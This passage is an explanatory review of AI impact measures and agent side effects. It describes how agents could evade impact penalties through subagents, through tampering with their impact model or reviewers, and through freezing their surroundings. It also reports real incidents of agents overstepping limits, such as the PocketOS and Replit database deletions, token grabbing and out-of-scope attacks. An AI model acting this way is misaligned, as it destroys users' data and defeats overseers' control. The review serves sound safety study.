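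The penalty needs a larger weight when the evaluators score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline action. If the agent rates the harmful action 10 points above the baseline and the evaluators' scores for the two differ by 2, a weight of 5 is enough to block it. If those scores differ by only 0.1, the weight has to reach 100. At that weight, the agent also rejects a harmless action that it rates 40 points above the baseline if the evaluators' scores for that action and the baseline differ by 0.5. Poor evaluators can therefore make the agent much less useful even when the guarantee holds.

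Finally, someone or something has to observe the loss after each step. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in observing it only makes the guarantee take longer to become tight. Random errors that average to zero also matter less over time, but consistent errors do not go away. If the recorded loss is always 0.05 too low, the true long-run rate can be 5 percentage points above the target.

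### A test in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, played the games and rated about five possible actions at each step. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, each looking at one concern, such as harm or honesty.

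The games have no action for doing nothing, so the researchers used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They counted only violations beyond that minimum, which made the baseline safe by definition. The table shows results for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Method | Violation rate | Highest *λ* | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline action only | 0% | – | 35.0 |
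| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

A target of 10% roughly halved the violations, while the reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The rewards have margins of 7 to 13 points, so this drop could be due to chance. Overman and Bayati think the 5% target was missed because 100 steps were too few for the weight to settle.

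The agent with a 15% target earned slightly more than the one with no penalty. Overman and Bayati take this as a sign that good behaviour is often rewarded in this game, which makes it a fairly easy test of whether an agent can be both careful and effective. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified which actions were violations, so the measured rates depend on those classifications. In another test, a code-review task, the rate of harmful choices again stayed close to the target.

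### Rare disasters

A long-run rate is a reasonable target for harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as rude remarks in a game. It is a poor target for disasters, because the penalty's weight rises only after a loss has occurred. An agent that destroys a city's only water supply will be more careful on the next step, but the city will already have lost its water.

Setting a very low target does not solve this. With the same numbers as before, the guarantee allows a total loss of *αn* + 11. If *α* is one in a million, that still permits 12 disasters in the first million steps. Starting the weight at *L* reduces this to 2. The designer could set *α* to zero, but then the weight would never fall from *L* and the agent would take the baseline action forever.

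Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They recommend pairing it with a separate check on each action, which could stop a disastrous plan before the agent carries it out.

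## How a capable planner could defeat the measure

An agent penalised for measured impact looks for plans with a high reward and a low score on the measure. Some of these plans change the world very little, but others change it a great deal in ways the measure does not count, and the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless ones. Better planners find more plans of both kinds, so a measure that works for a weak agent may fail for a strong one. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their own proposals, noting that the AI may think of a loophole that its designers cannot.

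### Building a helper

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a loophole in measures that limit what an agent is able to do. The agent builds a *subagent*, a second agent that does the work while the first stands still. Armstrong worked through the examples by hand and did not train any agents.

His earlier post *Appendix* has the clearest case. A robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that let a robot teleport permanently, which stands for becoming very powerful. To prevent this, the designers use attainable utility preservation with the single auxiliary goal of reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to. With a discount of 0.9, this goal is worth about 0.73 to a robot two moves from an alcove and 0.81 to a robot one move away.

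The robot starts two moves away. If the penalty weight is high, it keeps exactly that distance along the whole corridor, zigzagging because the alcoves differ in depth. It presses the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, so the penalty works.

Now suppose parts for a second robot are within reach. The robot assembles a helper and programs it. At every stage, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the alcove two moves away, so the auxiliary goal is worth the same whether the robot carries on building or idles, and building incurs no penalty. The robot then switches the helper on and never does anything again. The stepwise baseline compares each of the robot's actions with doing nothing, and the robot is doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero. Meanwhile the helper walks into an alcove, learns to teleport and presses the blue button.

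In the later post, Armstrong also has the robot fit the helper's legs last and program it to stay still for its first two turns, so that activating the helper doesn't immediately change how soon the robot could reach its auxiliary goal.

Rollouts, which predict what would follow if the robot behaved in some standard way from now on, partly solve this problem. If the standard behaviour differs from what the robot will really do, the robot can program the helper to preserve the auxiliary goal only while the robot behaves in the standard way. Once the robot behaves differently, the helper no longer has to preserve the goal. This trick fails if the rollout assumes that the robot does nothing, because the robot really does nothing and the helper cannot tell the imagined case from the actual one. Rollouts based on the robot's current policy, which Lindner and colleagues recommend for other reasons,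 also prevent the trick.

But the comparison then becomes much the same as one with inaction since the helper was built, and a planner can get around this baseline too. Suppose a robot starts eight moves from a red button that it could walk to, so with the same discount the auxiliary goal is worth 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the auxiliary goal would be worth 0.9. The robot would incur a large penalty there, so it takes a long detour. A helper can take the short route without any penalty, because the robot is still eight moves from the red button. The formula treats the helper as part of the environment. Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder rolling past the button, because it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn.

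This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a call to "go south", the robot could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its auxiliary goal would be worth 0.9. The helper's route must also avoid the red button. Otherwise the auxiliary goal would become more valuable as the helper approached the button, because the robot would only have to wait.

A penalty on losses is harder to escape. If the robot has to give its only pair of legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and the value of the goal drops from 0.43 to 0. The robot can avoid this loss by keeping the helper under its command, but then the helper is only an extension of the robot. The table gives Armstrong's general results.

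| What the measure penalises | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed facts about the world | escaped | not escaped |
| Losses in what the agent could do | escaped | not escaped |
| Gains in what the agent could do | escaped | mostly escaped |

Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine attainable utility preservation much more than relative reachability, because attainable utility preservation is mainly meant to limit the agent's power. Naiff and Goel note that it makes no difference to measures of the world itself whether the agent acts directly or through something it has built. They add that an agent could persuade a human to act for it.

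An agent may not need a helper. Armstrong argues generally that these measures depend on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its score by limiting its own future options. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button, and the formula registers no gain because the robot could not have turned towards the button.

A helper would have to leave every auxiliary goal roughly unchanged, which is much harder when there are many. Armstrong replies that a capable agent also has far more ways of building a helper. The agent only has to bring the penalty below what it would incur by doing the job itself, not to zero.

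Commenters disagreed about the remedy. One thought that the formula fails because it does not distinguish subagents from people. He or she compared this to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on the son's age and much else, and concluded that a robust measure would need detailed information about its surroundings. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was irrelevant. SafeLife is weak evidence for this, because its agents could only create and destroy cells. But in a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main open challenge in impact measurement. He expected a clean definition of power to be possible, because he thought the problem came from a design choice and not from the difficulty of describing human values.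 If he is right, the argument refutes the existing formulas but does not rule out a better measure.

### Backups and partners

Armstrong also noticed a problem when two agents share a task. Suppose they divide the work equally, but either would do all of it if the other stopped. The result would then be almost exactly the same if either agent did nothing, so the measure counts each as having no impact, however large their joint effect.

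Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. In their asteroid example, each AI considers only worlds in which the other is off. Under this assumption, the measure counts the impact of AIs that back each other up, but it misses the impact of partners such as the two AIs aiming the laser, because neither achieves anything alone. If a completed job changes the world by 100 units, each agent's measured impact is as follows.

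| Arrangement | Other agent assumed on | Other agent assumed off |
|---|---|---|
| Backups, either of which can do the whole job | 0 | 100 |
| Partners, neither of which can do anything alone | 100 | 0 |

A designer could penalise each agent by the larger of the two numbers. That would cover both arrangements, but it would also stop the two AIs from deflecting the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein call their own remedy a patch and want a proof that no further problems remain. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, even though it may not yet be safe.

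### Freezing the surroundings

During one task, an agent could also set up a machine that would carry out the next task if the agent did nothing. Acting on the next task would then lead to the same result as doing nothing, so it would have no measured impact.

The designer could remove the agent's incentive to build a backup by making it minimise its total impact over all its tasks. But the agent would then have a reason to prepare its surroundings so that its later actions disturb them less. Suppose each task would otherwise disturb the weather by 5 units, and building a system to control the weather and prevent these disturbances has a one-time impact of 200 units. An agent that expects more than 40 tasks would reduce its total impact by building the system. Measuring the impact of each task separately removes this incentive but brings back the incentive to build a backup.

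A powerful agent might carry out a more ambitious version of the interference that Krakovna and colleagues observed in grid worlds. To keep the world on the course it would have taken without the agent, it might alter its programmers' brains so that they behave as if it had done nothing. It might spread across other galaxies to hold everything there in place. If its task is to paint cars pink, it might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody notices the new colour.

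An unlimited penalty leads to a related failure. If an agent sees a one-in-a-trillion chance of a change that carries a penalty of a quadrillion points, the expected penalty is 1,000 points, more than the 50 it could earn by crossing a room. It would spend its time reducing remote risks and never cross. Capping the penalty at 1,000 points would shrink the expected penalty to a billionth of a point, but an agent that had reached the cap could do any amount of further damage without added penalty.

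The best reply is that taking control of the weather is itself an enormous change, and a measure that counts gains in ability should penalise it heavily. This reply fails if the agent can pass the new ability to a helper. The freezing scenarios also require an agent that can control the weather or rewrite brains. They are a good reason not to rely on an impact measure to contain such an agent, but they hardly matter for a cleaning robot.

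### When every act changes everything

Some agents would defeat a measure just by understanding physics, without looking for a loophole. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* points out that running any important program changes later weather, when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have.

A measure that compares exact states of the world therefore puts nearly every plan at the maximum distance from the baseline. Suppose both ways of crossing the room incur the full penalty of 1,000 points. The direct route scores 46 − 1,000 and the detour 44 − 1,000, so the direct route is still 2 points ahead, just as it would be without the penalty.

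This failure could appear late. An agent with a rough model of the world predicts only a few consequences of each action, so the penalty distinguishes careful plans from careless ones and the agent behaves well in tests. As its model improves, the agent predicts that every action affects everything, and the penalty no longer separates the two. Lindner and colleagues agree that the problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, but they advise against limiting that ability because agents need it to avoid side effects. They add that sensitivity to an agent's actions is harmful mainly when those actions are ordinary ones, such as moving around. If only firing a weapon has unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty for firing it barely reduces the agent's usefulness.

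The main proposal is to count only foreseeable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, excuse an AI whose choice of breakfast swings a close election, and Naiff and Goel think people who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean predictable ones. Under this rule, an agent may disturb next month's weather by accident but may not steer a hurricane towards a city, because its plan would make the hurricane far more likely.

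Harm can be almost certain even when nobody can foresee who will suffer it. Suppose a pollutant gives each of ten million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. About ten more people will die, but a measure that tracks each person's chance of survival separately, and penalises only the largest change, registers a change of only one in a million.

Tracking the total number of deaths may not help. If about 80,000 of these people die every year anyway, random variation moves the total by nearly 300, so ten extra deaths barely change the probability of any particular total. The measure has to compare the expected number of deaths, which rises by ten. Counting foreseeable effects is safe only if the designer chooses the right quantity to predict.

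The rule also makes the penalty depend on the agent's own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that estimates probabilities. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to have low impact too, but this does not fully reassure them. For example, if the designers have defined the penalty as the output of a particular box, the AI could rewire the box. Naiff and Goel think an AI would be more tempted to tamper with its impact model than with its rewards, because a false model of its impact also removes an obstacle to its real-world goals. In 2023 they found little research on this.

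Chaos is a decisive objection to measures that compare exact states, but a weaker one to measures of what remains possible. An intact vase can still hold flowers whatever the weather does. Uncertainty about consequences is also not specific to impact measures. Schimpf and Fluri argue that even an AI with complete knowledge of human values could cause catastrophic side effects, because it could not reliably predict the results of its actions.

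### The choice of what to count

Any measure of change depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose one robot breaks a 2-kilogram vase and another moves ten 5-kilogram chairs across a room.

| What the measure counts | Breaking the vase | Moving the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects changed | 1 | 10 |
| Mass moved | 2 kg | 50 kg |
| Changes that nobody can undo | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row matches what most owners would say, and even that row would rank a broken eggshell with a broken vase.

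Armstrong and Levinstein propose a list of billions of unrelated variables so that no one has to choose them carefully. They expect the measure to become rapidly harder to evade as the list grows, since the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. The list can even include the whole county's electricity use, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

They concede that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set all the variables to whatever values it wanted. The list is meant to stop the AI before it gets that far, but it works only if the first steps towards a takeover would disturb something on the list, and a few discreet messages to the right people might not.

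A fixed description may also stop fitting the agent's understanding of the world. If a measure adds up the movements of atoms and the agent comes to think of the world as made of quarks, the measure might return zero for everything. Naiff and Goel compare this with a person who loses their faith and no longer sees private blasphemy as serious. They want the agent's idea of low impact to stay close to the human one as its model of the world changes.

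Lindner and colleagues recommend fairly coarse descriptions. For example, a system that forecasts online sales should model total demand rather than each customer. But chaotic effects also show up in coarse variables, such as whether it rains. An advanced system may also perform better if it is free to change its own description, and the designer would then no longer control how detailed that description is.

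The measure may also depend on quantities the agent has to learn first. Schimpf and Fluri note that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method all need this learning period. If the agent learns in a simulation, what it learns may not carry over to the real world. If it learns in the real world, it acts without the measure's protection until it has finished. They therefore want guarantees that hold from the agent's first contact with the real world. They find that none of the three methods provides these, although attainable utility preservation has some useful partial results.

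Turner has argued that attainable utility preservation avoids having to choose a description of the world. Its auxiliary goals can be defined on the agent's observations, such as camera pixels, without specifying what objects the world contains. Critics expected random goals of this type to mostly reward trivial details. An agent might also satisfy them by feeding its own camera the right picture. Turner again replied that power helps with nearly any goal, so the penalty would still track power.

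This is a reasonable defence of using the method to prevent takeovers. It does not extend to the vase, because an agent can control its camera equally well whether the vase is whole or broken. Since the method depends on how the world is represented, it cannot protect everyday objects unless someone decides what to count. Whether power is an exception remains open.

### Whether impact can do without values

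Yudkowsky hoped that having few side effects might be a much simpler idea than having no bad ones. A list of everything the agent must not damage would be long and would fail as soon as the agent could affect something new. But if low impact has a simple core, an agent could learn it from a manageable number of examples, and people could understand what it had learned well enough to trust it in new situations.

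Yudkowsky also described how hard that core is to find. People who ask an agent to paint all cars pink accept that drivers will gasp when they see their cars, but not that the paint will be made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished. Both are consequences of the completed task, so calling one fine and the other bad brings values back in.

He considered a way to distinguish between consequences without relying on values, in which the agent could aim for consequences typical of its task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads to people noticing, whereas very few lead to self-copying machines. But an agent that shuts down a nuclear power plant should release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount.

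Armstrong (2021), in *General alignment plus human values*, denies that such a core exists. He writes that a useful AI has to have some impact, and that human values define which impacts are "large" or "dangerous". Krakovna took much the same view on AXRP. A reply to Armstrong's post accepts his claim but calls it a very weak conclusion. Any highly capable AI will have learned something about human values, and the language model GPT-3 had already learned a great deal. The practical questions are how much of this knowledge a measure needs and whether the agent will act on it.

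Lindner and colleagues give an example of a value-free penalty preventing something good. If an AI running a chemical plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it should do so, but the penalty would discourage it. Schimpf and Fluri want a measure to permit some very large impacts, because people may need one AI to protect them from another.

One reply is to exempt the effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that recommends one of a thousand stocks. If it is off, a random device picks one instead. A year later, its owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares worlds where the AI was on and the owners announced success with worlds where it was off and the random device happened to pick the best stock. The owners are rich in both, so their wealth does not count as impact, but any other change the AI made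 still counts. The method works only for results that luck has a reasonable chance of producing, which excludes most of what people would want a powerful AI to do.

Turner defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, and he applies this definition to people as well as agents. The destruction of the Earth matters to almost everybody, whatever their goals, so an agent can recognise that kind of impact without knowing which goals people have. A measure of it could therefore be nearly value-free. Losing a wedding ring is a small physical change that matters a great deal to one couple, and an agent can tell that it matters only by knowing something about them.

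Turner also gives a reason to keep values out of the impact measure as far as possible. Designers want the measure in case the agent has learned people's values wrongly. Suppose the learned values miss a certain danger 10% of the time. If an independent measure also misses it 10% of the time, both fail in only 1% of cases, but if the measure relies on the same learned values, both can fail in 10%.

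Naiff and Goel give further reasons to expect that impact is easier to learn than values. The measure has to be accurate only for small changes, where the agent is supposed to stay. For larger changes, it only has to steer the agent back towards small ones. It can also use substitutes for what people value. For example, few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would hugely affect things they do care about. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact once a model understands the world, though they warn that the model might learn to manipulate the classifier.

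The objection from values therefore defeats any measure meant to protect everything people care about without using information about what that is, but not a measure that targets catastrophes or learns roughly which changes matter. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* similarly replies to critics that nobody intended impact penalties as a complete solution to alignment.

### Deciding what to show a person

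An impact measure that cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones could still help people decide which effects to check. Yudkowsky considered this more modest use as a fallback. The agent would list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size, and its operators would decide which are acceptable. For a cancer cure, they would approve healthier patients and a larger population, and the agent would then keep its other effects small.

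This answers much of the objection from values. The operators can approve removing carbon dioxide or deflecting an asteroid, which a penalty would block. A false alarm takes a few minutes of their time and does not stop the task.

But reviewers have limited time. Yudkowsky imagined ten reviewers who can each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day, or 40 detailed and 400 quick checks in total, so they will miss a catastrophic action that comes 1,000th on the list. If the agent flags 1,000 large effects, of which ten are dangerous, and size is unrelated to danger among these, 400 quick checks will include about four of the ten. A better ranking would help, but it would need more information about what people care about.

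The agent may also influence the review. If it does better when operators approve more consequences, it has a reason to describe those consequences favourably or to steer operators towards tasks they will approve easily. The loopholes in the formula also remain, so a helper that adds nothing to the measured impact would appear at the bottom of the list, below trivial effects such as dust on the shelves.

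## Side effects of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. It reads a request, writes a command, reads the result and continues until it treats the task as finished. Because it acts on real computer systems, the impact measures that researchers developed in grid worlds are hard to apply to it.

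### Why the older measures do not carry over

Impact measures compare states of the world, so an agent must be able to describe and observe those states. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that this requirement limits impact measures to fairly simple environments. Even a folder of 300 files that an agent can only keep or delete has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a real agent can also edit the files, which adds more states.

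Attainable utility preservation does not need a list of states, but it requires training Q-values for each auxiliary goal. In SafeLife this training took a million steps, and no company will let an agent practise that much on its files. Calibrated Collective Oversight avoids the training by having other models score each action.

An agent also sees very little of the world it changes. On many systems, the command for deleting a folder prints nothing when it succeeds, whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of a thesis. Osogami notes that little research has studied impact measures for agents that observe only part of their environment.

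Doing nothing is also harder to define. A coding agent could stop, wait, ask a question or hand the work back, and these have different results. Stopping is usually safe before the work begins, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable. The agent also can't simulate the rest of the internet to find out what would have happened without it.

Osogami would regulate agents by their actions, which are easy to record, rather than by states. If experience shows that all action sequences up to a certain length are very safe, agents could take slightly longer ones without human involvement. The proposal addresses the risk of human extinction and assumes that single actions are harmless because developers can spot and exclude harmful ones. That assumption is too optimistic for more ordinary damage, since one command can delete a database.

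Language models have an advantage over the agents in the grid worlds, because they have learned a great deal about what people value. A model can predict, without being given a list of states, that a company would mind losing its customer records. The Outcome Pump had no such knowledge. But a model that can state what people would mind may still not use its knowledge of their values when it chooses its next command.

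### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

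The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

To do this, the agent looked for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion. Railway's system did not require confirmation. Crane writes that Railway also stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too.

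The latest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account differs in some respects. Abdelwahab writes in a company blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway recovered all the data. He says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Crane complains that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

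### What the agent's explanation shows

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent did not foresee the loss of the live data, so a penalty on the damage it predicted would have been close to zero.

The agent did intend the deletion itself by Ward and colleagues' test, because it deleted the volume to fix the mismatch. Nobody had asked it to do so, and it could have checked what the volume contained first. The incident therefore seems to combine an unforeseen effect with a disregarded risk.

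A plan-screening agent could have avoided the damage without knowing what was on the volume. Suppose it had estimated a 1% chance that the volume held live data, and valued the data at a million points and the repair at 50. The expected loss would have been 10,000 points, far more than the repair was worth, so the agent would have stopped to check.

This analysis takes the agent's explanation at face value, but that explanation is weak evidence. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an unhappy customer's question. Language models produce text that fits the conversation, and an admission of carelessness fits this one whether or not it describes what led to the command. A model that had never considered which environment the volume belonged to could have written the same thing. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also urges caution because some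 of the details come from the chatbot itself.

The agent's "confession" is also overstated. The agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given", but the rule it quoted about destructive commands covers only git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the deletion did not go through git. Most people would extend the rule to a database, but that takes judgement beyond the rule's wording.

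What the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Researchers could also rerun the agent many times from the same point, changing only whether a label identifies the volume as live data. If the label stopped the agent from deleting the volume, it had probably failed to predict the damage originally. If the agent still deleted the volume, it was probably disregarding the damage. Crane's post contains neither kind of evidence.

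When asked, the model could state the right course of action. It wrote that it should have consulted Crane or found a solution that destroyed nothing, so it had some of the necessary knowledge but did not act on it.

Nolan (2025) reported a similar case in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. An agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. That agent also apologised. More recent reports include TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, about the alleged deletion of 48,000 files in 103 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

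Anthropic has described related behaviour in Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company found rare cases of unauthorised emails and, in internal use, "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". None of these reports shows how common such accidents are, because news outlets rarely cover cases in which an agent does no damage.

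### Counting collateral damage

Benchmarks can measure how often agents cause side effects. To avoid the problem of unobservable states, researchers test agents in simulated software, whose full state a program can inspect. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes one such benchmark, AppWorld, which runs an agent's code in nine simulated applications and checks the final database for unintended changes. In effect, the check uses the starting state as its baseline and exempts the changes the task requires. This works as long as only the agent changes the simulation.

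Kovalenko and Redchych also cite ClawsBench, which tests agents on simulated mail, calendars and documents. Agents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs, even with full supporting software around the model. In another study they cite, leading models repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still being processed or the request had arrived twice. Repeating an action is harmless when renaming a file but not when making a payment. Adding a key to requests so that the receiving system could recognise duplicates cut such repeats from 28% to 4%.

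Kovalenko and Redchych's benchmark, EffectWorld, includes a simulated office with contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has a label for its effect on the world (compute, read, write or destroy), which the model does not normally see. "Destructive" covers everything the agent cannot undo, including sending an email, because the recipients will have read it.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, even though it was explicitly instructed to confirm before any irreversible action. It applied this rule inconsistently, asking first for about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. It also changed something unrelated in 10% of tasks. Qwen3-4B is far weaker than the models that companies use as coding agents, so its rate is poor evidence of theirs.

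### Favours that harm a third party

An agent can also cause damage by helping another agent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) give two agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent may edit only the files it owns and must ask a reviewer for changes to any others. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable for the remaining ten. One agent then cannot finish its task unless the other edits a file on its behalf without review, which the researchers call a favour. The agents have no shared reward, and nobody tells them to help each other.

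Some tasks are traps, in which the obvious edit breaks an absent team's service but an equally helpful safe edit always exists. The researchers count a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour fixes them. For each model, they ran 50 series of tasks with harmless warm-up tasks and 50 with traps as warm-up tasks.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless warm-up | Harmful favours on trap tasks, harmless warm-up | Harmful favours on trap tasks, warm-up with traps |
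|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 1% |

The agents did not know by default that an edit would harm the absent team. But the Claude agents nearly always chose a safe edit, which suggests that a careful agent could find one with the information available. The other three models did much less harm after a warm-up with just two traps, so they seem capable of more care than they usually took.

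An agent can be careful about damage without following procedure. In a second benchmark based on real open-source projects, Claude did favours in 89% of tasks, more than any other model.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the harm, using only the GPT model and 200 trap tasks per condition. A penalty for favours that harmed the absent team cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. They also tried two kinds of feedback without a penalty. One listed the edited files whenever something had failed, and the other identified the exact code responsible.

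| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing the edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback identifying the cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours while the number of safe ones rose by 20, so the agents did not become safer merely by helping less. Feedback about the cause worked almost as well as the penalty and led to more safe favours, which suggests that much of the original harm came from not knowing the consequences. But this feedback only arrives after something has broken, so it could not have prevented a first mistake from damaging a database.

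Rules in the agents' instructions had mixed results. In a separate set of runs, agents did favours in 86% of tasks by default. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this to 61%, but about 44% of favours on traps were still harmful. Agents read the requests in a shared channel and volunteered to help. Telling them to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. The agents that owned the files still finished their own tasks, but the agents that needed help finished none of theirs.

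### Penalties during training

Developers often train agents by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a final test. A destructive command that does not affect the test therefore does not reduce the reward, like breaking the vase in the robot's path. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a penalty each time a program detects a forbidden action, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database.

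The penalty also lets the agent learn even when every attempt fails. In the type of training Li and Shi use, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts all fail and score 0, the average is also 0, and the agent can't learn which attempt was better. If two of them included a destructive command with a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5, so the clean attempts are half a point above it and the destructive ones half a point below. The agent learns to avoid the command although it has not yet solved the task.

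Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, again with a Qwen3-4B model and with five random seeds.

| Training | Task success | Violations per episode | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 12.2% | 3.71 | about 4 |
| Outcome and penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | about 13 |

The penalty cut violations to less than a fifth without making the agent passive. The difference in task success is small compared with the variation between seeds. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment does not show whether a competent agent could be as careful and still complete its tasks. Li and Shi did get high task success with almost no violations in simpler simulated tasks.

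With only a penalty for breaking rules and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero for every seed, because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi therefore also reward the agent for complying, for example when it carries out a required check, and they start it off with a few scripted examples of good behaviour.

The researchers wrote the penalties by hand, so the method has the same weakness as subtracting 10 points for a broken vase. They also disclose that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

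Kovalenko and Redchych found that correct behaviour learned with one set of tools may not carry over to new ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on examples of correct behaviour in the simulated office, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%, with no unconfirmed destructive calls. They then moved it to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks, while the trained versions made 24 to 37. The trained versions paid without asking in up to 19 of 28 purchases, and paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer.

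The researchers think the model had learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before any irreversible action. Adding each tool's effect to its description and varying the tool names in training only reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Three other small models also became less careful in the shop after training, although some had hardly used the shop's tools before. Larger models may generalise better, but these experiments did not include any.

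### What developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how new models behaved in tests. Anthropic calls actions "reckless" when they ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a commentary on its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the related model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions while pursuing a user's goals.

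OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* treats accidental destruction of data as a separate topic. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access. Astra also produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

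In one test, OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

For this test, OpenAI drew on a real incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Astra, with its cyber-security filters switched off, had attacked targets outside its scope in some simulated runs, and had done so more often than Sol. OpenAI's figure of 0% on one test therefore does not show that Astra always stays within its limits.

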